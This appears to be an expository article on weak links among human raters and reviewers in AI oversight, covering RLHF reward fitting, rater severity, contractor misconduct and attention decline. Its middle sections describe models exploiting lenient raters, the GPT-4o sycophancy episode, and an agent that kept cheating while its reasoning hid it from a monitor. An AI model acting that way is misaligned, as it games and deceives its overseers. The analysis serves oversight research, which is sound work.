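# Weak links among human raters in AI oversight

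## Where human judgement enters AI oversight, and what makes a rater a weak link

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people judge what an AI system has produced or proposes to do, and acting on their verdicts. Some verdicts are used in training and change how the system behaves later. Others determine whether a piece of code or an action may go ahead. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgement at every stage of the process, from choosing training data to supervising systems in use.

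There is far more material than one person could judge, so developers divide it among a pool of people. Raters make judgements that developers use to train or score a model, and reviewers decide whether an output or an action may go ahead. Members of a pool differ in skill and in how lenient they are, and any of them can be tired. A capable model, or its training process, might therefore come to depend on the members who are easiest to satisfy.

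### Three pools of judges

Paid raters are the oldest of these pools. Companies hire them through data-work platforms and typically ask them which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a safety report that accompanied their release, states that such workers still do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The platforms often pay by the example, which gives workers a reason to cut corners, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out.

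Users are a much larger pool of raters, and nobody has selected them, trained them or told them what to look for when they press thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, warns against treating their preferences as a measure of good oversight, because users favour fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model markedly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered people at the expense of sound judgement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra training signal, which probably amplified the shift. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked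 it. OpenAI followed the users' verdict and launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

Reviewers approve work before it takes effect. Many of them are programmers using a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes and runs code by itself. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on most of its subscription plans, but the program still returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. In its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, AISI expects that any costly step based on an automated filter will eventually need a human to confirm it.

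### How ratings become rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for using ratings to change a model's behaviour. It starts with raters comparing answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset. When two models were asked who the president of South Africa was, one answered Jacob Zuma, while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

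Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer raters would prefer. It assigns each answer a number, *r*, and the usual link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. When two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance of preferring A is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences. Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

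If nine of ten raters prefer an accurate answer to a flattering one, the reward lead that best fits that pair alone is ln(9/1), or about 2.2. If a rater who falls for flattery replaces one of the nine, the accurate answer still wins, but its lead drops to ln(8/2), or about 1.4. When only one rater has judged a pair, that person's choice is the only direct evidence about it, although a real reward model also learns from similar pairs.

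In the last step, an algorithm adjusts the main model so that its answers earn a higher average reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the model may drift into exploiting flaws in the reward model. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons using direct preference optimisation, which relies on the same formula and labels.

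*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the true quality of an output, the rating that a person with limited time gives it, and the reward used in training. The rating differs from true quality wherever the person errs. Developers derive the training reward from these ratings, so it includes the same errors, and an algorithm that raises the reward does not necessarily raise true quality.

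Preference records usually omit the rater's identity. A typical record, as described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), contains only a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The standard formula also assumes that every rater's choices follow the same probabilities. A reward model fitted this way cannot represent that a particular rater is lenient, but it can still learn to favour a feature of answers, such as a confident tone, that lenient raters happened to reward.

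Prompts may reveal information about a rater that the rating record leaves out. When a user writes a question and then rates the answer, the model reads text that reflects the user's vocabulary, opinions and apparent expertise. The same applies to paid raters who hold open-ended conversations with a model. Deleting raters' names from the data protects their anonymity less in these cases than when they judge prompts somebody else wrote.

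RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025, updated November 2026), places it beside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the result. AI-generated feedback has also replaced some human labelling. According to Lambert, preference training mostly deals with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Human raters therefore still do much of the work that has no answer key, which makes a poor rater harder to spot.

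### Catch rates and weak links

Suppose two reviewers each see 100 outputs, of which 20 are faulty, and both approve all 80 sound ones. The careful reviewer rejects 18 of the faulty outputs and the lax reviewer rejects four. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of faulty outputs he or she rejects, which is 90% for the careful reviewer and 20% for the lax one. The false approval rate is the share of faulty outputs the reviewer accepts, which is 10% for the careful reviewer and 80% for the lax one. Their overall accuracy differs much less, at 98% and 84%, because most of the outputs were sound and both reviewers approved all of those.

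Real catch rates can be lower than the lax reviewer's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers approved or refused an agent's requests during a coding session. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic published the figure to support its own automated check, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects.

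People did far better on a different task in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on safety-related questions. Without AI help, committees of three correctly judged 89.7% of one set of detailed unsafe plans for an AI agent. The studies differ too much for us to rank the two groups of people by these results. Shi's raters were asked about a plan they had been given, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding job and did not know which part of their behaviour was being studied. That alone could account for much of the gap.

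A weak link is therefore any rater, working condition or type of question for which bad outputs are approved much more often than the pool's average.

The lax reviewer above is the most familiar kind of weak link. Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency among the ways raters differ, though it takes some care to tell a lenient or unskilled rater from one who disagrees.

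Working conditions can also make a competent reviewer a weak link. In Anthropic's test, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Replacing the reviewer without changing the queue would therefore fix little.

People handle some questions badly regardless of who they are or how rested they are. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. These rates don't measure how many faults people catch, because a user may reject a plan that has nothing wrong with it, but they suggest that people examine plans more closely than they usually examine commands. The tools that raters use can also create weaknesses. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from a model, their accuracy was more than 30 percentage points higher than that of unassisted raters on a set of questions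 about bias, but 26.3 points lower on a set of factual questions.

Whether a rater is a weak link depends on the rest of the pool. If nearly every rater overlooks the same kind of error, no single rater is a weak link in this sense, but a model can still benefit from the error. Shi and colleagues use "the weak link" more broadly, for whichever human is at the end of the oversight chain. Pool-wide exploitation means using weaknesses that most raters share, without any information about who is judging. Targeted exploitation means behaving badly only with the raters or users who would approve of it.

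### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about targeted exploitation rests on four claims, and each of them could be false of a given pool.

1. Raters differ. Some people in the pool, or the same people under some conditions or on some questions, approve faulty outputs much more often than the rest.
2. The differences are discoverable. Something in what the model reads, or in the pattern of rewards it receives, varies with how easily the judge approves.
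3. The combining rule lets the differences matter. A lenient verdict reaches the final decision, or the reward, without enough stricter verdicts to cancel it.
4. Training or strategy rewards using them. A model that does worse work for lenient judges ends up with more reward, or closer to some goal of its own, than a model that does not.

If all four hold, faulty outputs will concentrate among the reviewers who catch the fewest, and the pool's average catch rate will overstate the protection the pool gives. Suppose ten reviewers each decide alone, and nine catch 90% of faults while one catches 20%. Their average catch rate is 83%, so 17% of faulty outputs get through when they are assigned at random. If they all go to the weakest reviewer, 80% get through, even though each reviewer's catch rate is unchanged.

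A designer needs to break only one of the four, and which one is easiest to break depends on the pool. A model has little information about paid raters who are randomly assigned to judge other people's prompts. A coding agent has more, because it usually works with one user at a time and the session record includes that user's earlier approvals. A weak link is even easier to discover when it is a type of question, because the model can see the question and doesn't need to know anything about the reviewer.

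### Exploitation without a plan

A model could come to favour lenient judges without scheming to find them. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) describes how training alone could produce this behaviour. Its example is an email agent that negotiates deals and must never disclose the private messages it handles. One version of the agent always keeps this rule, while another keeps it only where scoring would register a breach. In those cases, both comply and earn the same reward. Where scoring would miss a breach and disclosure is the only way to close the deal, the conditional agent earns the reward for success and the one that always keeps the rule does not. Over many rounds, training makes the conditional behaviour more likely, and this effect is stronger when developers put more weight on finishing the task.

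One rater in a pool may overlook disclosures. If some cue in the prompt tends to appear when that rater is scoring, a model earns more reward by disclosing only when the cue is present than by never disclosing or by disclosing everywhere, which careful raters would penalise. No part of the system has to represent the rater as lenient for this to happen. Without a usable cue, training can favour only behaviour that works on the raters as a whole, which is pool-wide exploitation.

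Baum and colleagues make a claim only about the direction in which training pushes a model. The strength of the push depends on how often success requires an unnoticed breach, and they do not hold that every trained model behaves conditionally. They also grant that training may well favour simple behaviour, which would favour an agent that always complies. Still, there is evidence that models can come to exploit human judges without developers planning it. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF on ordinary reward signals led people to approve wrong answers more often. By calling this effect "unintended", they mean only that the developers did not intend it.

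Planned exploitation requires more of the model, which has to represent the review process, estimate who or what will judge its work, and act accordingly. Models already show some of these abilities. Anthropic reports in its system card that it screened training episodes for cases in which the model noted that it was being graded, and found them more often in agentic coding tasks than in alignment tasks. Noticing a grader is still well short of planning to exploit a weak one. Baum and colleagues cite a case closer to planning, in which researchers deliberately trained a model on tasks it could cheat on. In some of its written reasoning, the model weighed the gain from an exploit against the chance that a monitor would catch it.

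A model that has learned habits from its raters and a model that plans around them can behave identically, doing sound work for strict judges and poor work for lenient ones. Written reasoning may reveal a plan, but reasoning that shows no plan is weak evidence that there isn't one. In another experiment that Baum and colleagues discuss, an agent trained against a monitor of its reasoning kept cheating while its reasoning stopped showing it. The difference between habit and planning matters most when the pool of raters changes. Habits depend on cues that were present in training, and may fail with new people who give off different ones. A model that plans could work out from a few exchanges how closely a new reviewer reads, even if no rater in its training resembled that person.

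## Telling an unskilled or lenient rater from one who disagrees

Suppose a chatbot tells a man with mild chest pain to rest and call his doctor in the morning. Three raters reject the answer and a fourth approves it. Her approval looks the same in the record whatever her reason. She may have skipped a line, or seen the problem and let it pass, as she lets most things pass. She may not know that mild chest pain can be a sign of a heart attack, or she may know that and believe that sending every such patient to an emergency department does more harm than good.

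The weak-link argument assumes that some people approve faulty outputs much more often than others. Disagreement among raters is easy to find, but only some of it supports this assumption. Random slips need not recur, whereas leniency and lack of skill persist and lead raters to approve faulty outputs. Differences in values also persist, but whether they lead to false approvals depends on what the developer wanted the ratings for.

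### Hard cases

A designer can detect a slip by showing the rater the same answer again a few weeks later. This works badly with a rater who is always in a hurry. If he approves whatever he has no time to read, nearly all his slips are approvals, and he makes them often enough to look lenient. A rater's attention also varies over a day, which makes slips even harder to tell from leniency.

Leniency and lack of skill both produce high scores. Suppose two raters each average six out of seven on a batch that is half faulty. One gives the sound answers a seven and the faulty ones a five, while the other gives everything a six. The first is lenient, and a developer can correct for that by setting a higher bar for her scores. The second cannot tell the answers apart, so no adjustment to his scores will recover the faults he missed. To distinguish the two raters, the developer needs to mix gold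 items, which are tasks whose right answer is already known, into their ordinary work.

Telling a lack of skill from a difference of values is even harder. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses the remark "Whatever you say, boss" to illustrate a rater who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it. She gives the remark the same label as a rater who notices the sarcasm and doesn't mind it. Asking for reasons helps tell them apart, because pointing out the sarcasm would change her label but not the other rater's.

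Chew and colleagues looked for lasting differences among annotators deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and gave their reasons. Two months later, each judged the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. The four barely differed as labellers but differed greatly as judges. The typical judge accepted about 90% of the labels. By the study's estimates, a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept about 97%, and one standard deviation stricter about 76%.

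Four people are too few to show how wide the spread usually is. The contrast still matters for oversight because raters and reviewers judge work they did not produce. An entrance test in which they do the task themselves could miss large differences in how readily they approve someone else's attempt.

Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's reasoning more often than their general strictness would predict. This suggests shared values, though Chew and colleagues point out that a shared rule of thumb or the same training would produce the same pattern.

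### Measuring severity

Educational testing has long had to deal with harsh and generous markers, and one of its standard tools is the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied it to people's ratings of AI outputs. For a rater deciding between a score of *k* and the score just below it, the model states:

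ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds that the rater gives the higher of the two scores. Theta (θ) is the quality of the output. Delta (δ) is the difficulty of the item, which here means the criterion. A high score may be harder to earn for covering a whole article than for writing clear English. Rho (ρ) is the rater's severity, which is negative for a lenient rater. Tau (τₖ) is the threshold between the two scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater their own thresholds so that the model can distinguish a severe rater from one who avoids both ends of the scale.

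For an output with a quality of 2, a criterion with a difficulty of 0.5 and a threshold of zero, a rater of average severity (ρ = 0) choosing between two neighbouring scores gives the higher one 82% of the time. A lenient rater (ρ = −1) gives the higher score 92% of the time, and a severe rater (ρ = 1) gives it 62% of the time.

The model estimates output quality and rater severity together, without an answer key, by using the overlap in raters' work. If one group of raters scores a batch that nobody else sees, their high scores could mean good outputs or generous raters, and the model cannot separate the two. A developer who collects only one rating per output to save money may therefore be unable to measure leniency, unless the raters are linked in some other way.

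The ratings came from an early OpenAI study of RLHF, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from one to seven on factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The dataset holds 6,312 ratings of summaries from 19 sources, including human writers and a range of language models. At least two raters scored each of 371 summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement on these with weighted kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and large disagreements count for more than small ones. Kappa ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for factual accuracy. These figures are low partly because the raters gave so many sevens, which makes agreement by chance likely. On factual accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time.

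Most of the 15 raters had severity estimates near zero. R02, R06 and R08 were consistently lenient, while R04, R10 and R12 were mostly severe. R10 also kept to the middle of the scale.

Adjusting for these habits changed which models looked best. On raw averages, T5 ranked first among the AI systems, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries of similar articles and then an RLHF model. After the adjustment, two RLHF models took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. The raters who scored the new leader, including R10, had been severe.

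The new ranking is less certain than the finding that raters differ. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to each source of summaries because they could not estimate a single model that included the source. Adding the same amount to every output's quality and every rater's severity leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so scores from separate fits are comparable only if the fits share a zero point. A rater's estimated severity also varied from one source to another, and some of these estimates were based on few ratings. The paper presents its results as a proof of concept.

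This model estimates each rater's severity relative to the other raters, so anyone looking for weak links can mistake an accurate rater for a harsh one. R04, R10 and R12 gave fewer sevens than the others. They may have been harsh, or they may have noticed faults in the summaries that the others missed. If most of the raters miss a kind of fault, the few who catch it will look severe, and the adjustment will raise their scores towards everyone else's.

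Even the direction of the scale needs checking. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the same kind of model to 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had labelled for hate speech. In that study, a "severe" rater is one who is reluctant to call a comment hateful, whereas a safety team would probably call that person lenient.

Sachdeva and Boudol also show how to test whether a rater's severity depends on the subject. They added a term for the group a comment targets and applied it to nine AI models acting as raters. Of the 126 adjustments this produced, 82 were statistically significant. The same term could distinguish human raters who are lenient about everything from those who are lenient only on a particular subject. Leniency on one subject suggests a conviction or a gap in knowledge, and telling those apart would still require asking the rater for reasons.

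### Do experts agree?

Hiring experts ought to remove much of the disagreement that comes from lack of skill. The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, a medical evaluation that OpenAI published in 2025, in which physicians decided whether a chatbot's answer met a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. HealthBench's own analysis put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%.

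Very little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others overall. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while the criterion accounted for 15.8%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

This is the best evidence against the first premise, at least for screened professionals, but it doesn't rule the premise out. A 2.4% share of the variation corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often a physician approves. If a quarter of the answers deserve to fail, and a lenient physician's additional approvals all go to those answers, one standard deviation of leniency would lower the share of bad answers the physician catches by about 26 percentage points. That is a worst case, but it shows that a small share of the variation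 could hide a large difference in how many bad answers physicians catch.

Neither the physician nor the criterion explains the remaining 81.8% of the variation. It includes momentary slips and differences in how generally reliable physicians react to particular cases. These can't be cleanly separated with a median of two physicians per case. The errors of a cardiologist who is a weak link only on skin conditions would also fall in this remainder. Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether working within one's specialty had an effect and found none, but they had to infer specialties from the cases each physician had judged, and they describe the test as underpowered.

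Clearer questions with more context might reduce disagreement a little. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

How often experts agree with each other depends heavily on what they are judging. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts labelling texts agreed 93% of the time on texts where language models also tended to agree, and 60% of the time on texts where the models were divided. Crowd workers' agreement was relatively low on both kinds. Even capable people normally disagree on hard texts, so low agreement on easy ones is a better sign that a pool of raters is unskilled.

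In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored an AI system's analyses of court judgments and gave identical scores 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the criterion. But most of the analyses got the same high marks. Two raters who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree, so a designer can learn little from their agreement about how many faults either would catch.

AI graders now agree with physicians about as much as physicians agree with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) measured agreement on HealthBench verdicts, with 1 as a perfect match. Physicians scored 0.672 when each was compared with the others who had judged the same case, and Gemma-4-31B, an openly available model, scored 0.698 against the same physicians. The physicians were judging answers from older models that have since been surpassed. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers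 and split over borderline ones. If newer models make fewer blatant mistakes, a larger share of their remaining faults may be ones that experts disagree about.

### Weak by whose standard?

HealthBench's creators listed risk tolerance among the reasons physicians disagree. Whether a physician who tolerates more risk is a weak rater depends on why the developer asked for the rating. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles a rater's label can have.

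In the first, which Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for developers who have no time to judge every output. OpenAI described its raters this way in the research behind InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. When selecting them, it counted less than 75% agreement with its researchers against an applicant. On this account, a weak rater is anyone who disagrees with the developer, even if the rater is right.

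Developers can also use labels as evidence about something they don't already know. Coyne puts Anthropic's early RLHF research in this category. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, although it banned a few whose work was very poor. When labels are evidence about facts, a weak rater is one who lacks knowledge or care. If they are evidence of public opinion, a rater with unusual opinions does no harm, and the concern is whether the pool of raters resembles the public.

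On the third account, raters have authority, and their verdicts bind the developer because of whom they represent, much as a jury's verdict does. Disagreeing cannot make such a rater weak if their view is reasonable. Answering at random or handing the work to a chatbot still could, because then the rater has not judged anything.

Whether the rater who approved the chest-pain answer made a mistake depends on what her rating is for. If the developer's guidelines direct patients with chest pain to emergency care, she failed to apply them. If the question is whether patients who wait until morning come to harm, her approval is evidence, and medical data can show it to be mistaken. If the question is how much risk the public will accept to keep emergency departments free, her vote counts as much as anyone's.

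Developers often leave the rater's role unstated. Coyne notes that OpenAI's raters were told to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but not whether to apply company policy, public standards or their own. He suggests that such vague instructions may partly explain why agreement among raters is so often low. He advises splitting the task into separate questions and settling the rater's role for each. For example, a developer might use gold items for questions of medical fact and a representative panel, with no answer key, for questions of offensiveness.

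Quality control that doesn't separate unskilled or lenient raters from those who disagree can remove the wrong people. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods of filtering out spammers, people who submit answers without doing the work, on two datasets. Earlier checks had identified the spammers in both, 19 of 123 raters in a dataset about harmful language and 40 of 207 in the other. The filters often removed honest raters with minority opinions instead. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average label away from what the honest raters had said.

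These methods tend to treat unusual or erratic answers as a sign of spam. But most of the real spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. In simulations, most of the filters struggled with a spammer who always gave the most common response. In a review pool where most outputs are sound, that spammer would approve everything, and an agreement filter may well keep them and drop a careful rater who disagrees.

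*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a statistical model that uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove noise while keeping consistent disagreements between groups. In tests on synthetic data, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional methods of combining ratings. It cannot preserve a lone dissenter's view if the rest of their group does not share it.

### Ratings with no settled view behind them

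All three of Coyne's roles apply only if the rater has a judgement to give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels record no stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. A rater should give similar scores to the same item at different times, to the same content in different words, to the same options in a different order, and to different items that involve the same value. Existing datasets seldom repeat items, so they could apply only the first two tests directly.

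In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, one person scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The user had written "Hello" and the chatbot had offered to help. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The second case is harder to classify as a slip or a difference of values, because a reader could sincerely call the answer balanced or evasive, and this rater may have seen it first as balanced and later as evasive.

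Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical content scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no preference in 25 cases and formed one on the spot in 14. These shares apply to cases selected for inconsistency, and they depend on the researchers' own reading of each case. In the wider data, the median PRISM rater still gave scores at least 15 points apart on over half of the near-identical pairs they rated.

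The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of the harmfulness of requests to an AI system. When two requests meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

These errors do not cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Some of the 13-point gap may be arithmetic, since a person who answers at random averages about 50 and will look lenient on requests that others score well above that. Whatever the cause, an unreliable rater can have the same effect on oversight as a lenient one.

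Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the raters' inconsistency, because it persisted among raters who had passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of it, so a developer could not screen for it with a questionnaire. They do not know whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

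Consistency tests also miss some kinds of weakness. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass all four tests, and so will a rater who approves everything.

### Contractors, pay and chatbots

Datasets released for research contain little information about the commercial pools of raters who help train the leading models. Most public information about these pools comes from leaked documents and workers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and score and criticise a set of possible answers. Under their guides, they should reward accuracy and a suitably warm style, and discourage sycophancy.

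A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for having a chatbot do their work. One contractor said that it happened all the time and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which supplies some of these workers, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. None of the four explanations for disagreement covers that person. Deliberately picking the worst answer takes some skill, because the rater has to recognise it.

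An earlier programme at Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, drew similar complaints. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, about work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to the documents, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot text to a programme meant for experts. Former contractors said that many of these people still got paid, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location. Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before it reached customers. The two accounts are partly compatible, since safeguards could remove most of the spam even if contributors submitted a lot of it.

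Honest workers may also lack the time or training to judge well. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, found a median wage of $15 an hour. Among workers who were given an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. Both groups campaign for better conditions and the sample is small, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. If they are even roughly right, some of what a Rasch model would record as a rater's leniency is due to employers allowing too little time.

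These reports show that a large commercial pool can contain both conscientious raters and raters whose approval means very little, as the first premise requires. None of them gives the share of ratings that are bad.

Weak raters are harder to find when they use AI. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 33–46% of crowd workers used language models for writing tasks. It also compares one expert's repeated labelling of the same texts with that of AI models. The expert divided the texts in the same places each time but often changed the labels, and the paper suggests that labels as stable as the divisions are a sign of a machine. One expert is weak evidence for a general test, but a rater who pastes in a chatbot's verdicts could look more consistent than an honest colleague and would do well on checks meant to expose careless work. OpenAI's contractors who check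 other contractors' work are told not to use AI-detection software, which their guide calls unreliable. They are told to judge the overall pattern instead, looking for signs such as repetitive wording and tasks finished unusually fast.

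## How a good reviewer's attention declines

Even a skilled and honest reviewer can become a weak link late in a shift. Most outputs are sound, so much of the job is waiting for a rare flawed one. Psychologists have studied how people cope with such work since the Second World War. They use "vigilance" to mean the ability to stay focused and alert to signals over long periods.

The research started with British airmen who watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the airmen were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial by the same distance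 every second, and reported when it skipped a step, which it did 12 times in 20 minutes. After half an hour they missed many more skips, and they did no better for the rest of a two-hour session. Volunteers who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully.

Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. The National Academies put the initial drop among Mackworth's volunteers at only about 10%, but the decline comes early. Across many later experiments, performance stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half the loss came in the first 15. Wanting to do well seems to help little. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that an interruption or feedback on performance helped Mackworth's volunteers, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

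Reading code is more absorbing than watching a dial. In some experiments with complex displays, performance barely fell over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. A designer therefore can't treat half an hour as the length of a safe reviewing shift.

### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a typical experiment, volunteers search a screen for a letter T among many Ls, and the experimenter varies how often a T appears. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. The effect can be much larger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for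 78 illegal items and spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Training does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and US airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms.

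Signal detection theory separates two reasons for a miss. A reviewer may be unable to tell a faulty output from a sound one, or may notice something odd and decide that it doesn't justify a rejection. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well the reviewer can tell the two kinds of output apart. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the reviewer demands before rejecting. In the standard version of the theory:

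catch rate = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)

share of sound outputs rejected = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If a share *p* of outputs is faulty, a reviewer maximizes correct verdicts by setting *c* at ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d*′.

For a reviewer with a *d*′ of 2, the best criterion is zero when half the outputs are faulty, and the reviewer catches 84% of the faults. When 10% are faulty, the best criterion rises to 1.1 and the reviewer catches 46%. When 1% are faulty, it rises to 2.3 and the reviewer catches about 10%. The reviewer is equally good at telling sound work from faulty work in all three cases. The same reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of a model's faults as the model improves. Demanding more evidence of a fault when faults are rare is reasonable if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but in oversight a missed fault usually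 does more harm than a needless rejection.

People do shift their criteria in this direction. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded far more evidence when targets were rare, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not reliably change, and the size of the shift did not reliably differ between professionals and novices. The true shift is probably less than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme effects, which can happen when weak results go unpublished.

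The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every search whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Reviewers of AI outputs rarely get such immediate feedback, so the shift may be smaller for them than it was in the laboratory.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer another explanation for why people miss targets more often when they are rare. In their study, 60 people each searched 1,420 screens. A target appeared on 10% of the screens for some people and on 50% for others. After a quarter of the screens, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of low prevalence.

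It is hard to tell whether a reviewer's attention has wandered or the reviewer has become more reluctant to report a problem. Klein and Feltmate point out that people who stop attending find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms, much as they would if they had become less sensitive and more reluctant to report a target. Some misses may have a simpler cause, such as responding too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people who missed rare targets this way could often correct the mistake when given the chance. Correcting a mistaken approval helps only if somebody can still stop the approved action.

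### Do reviewers get used to an AI's code?

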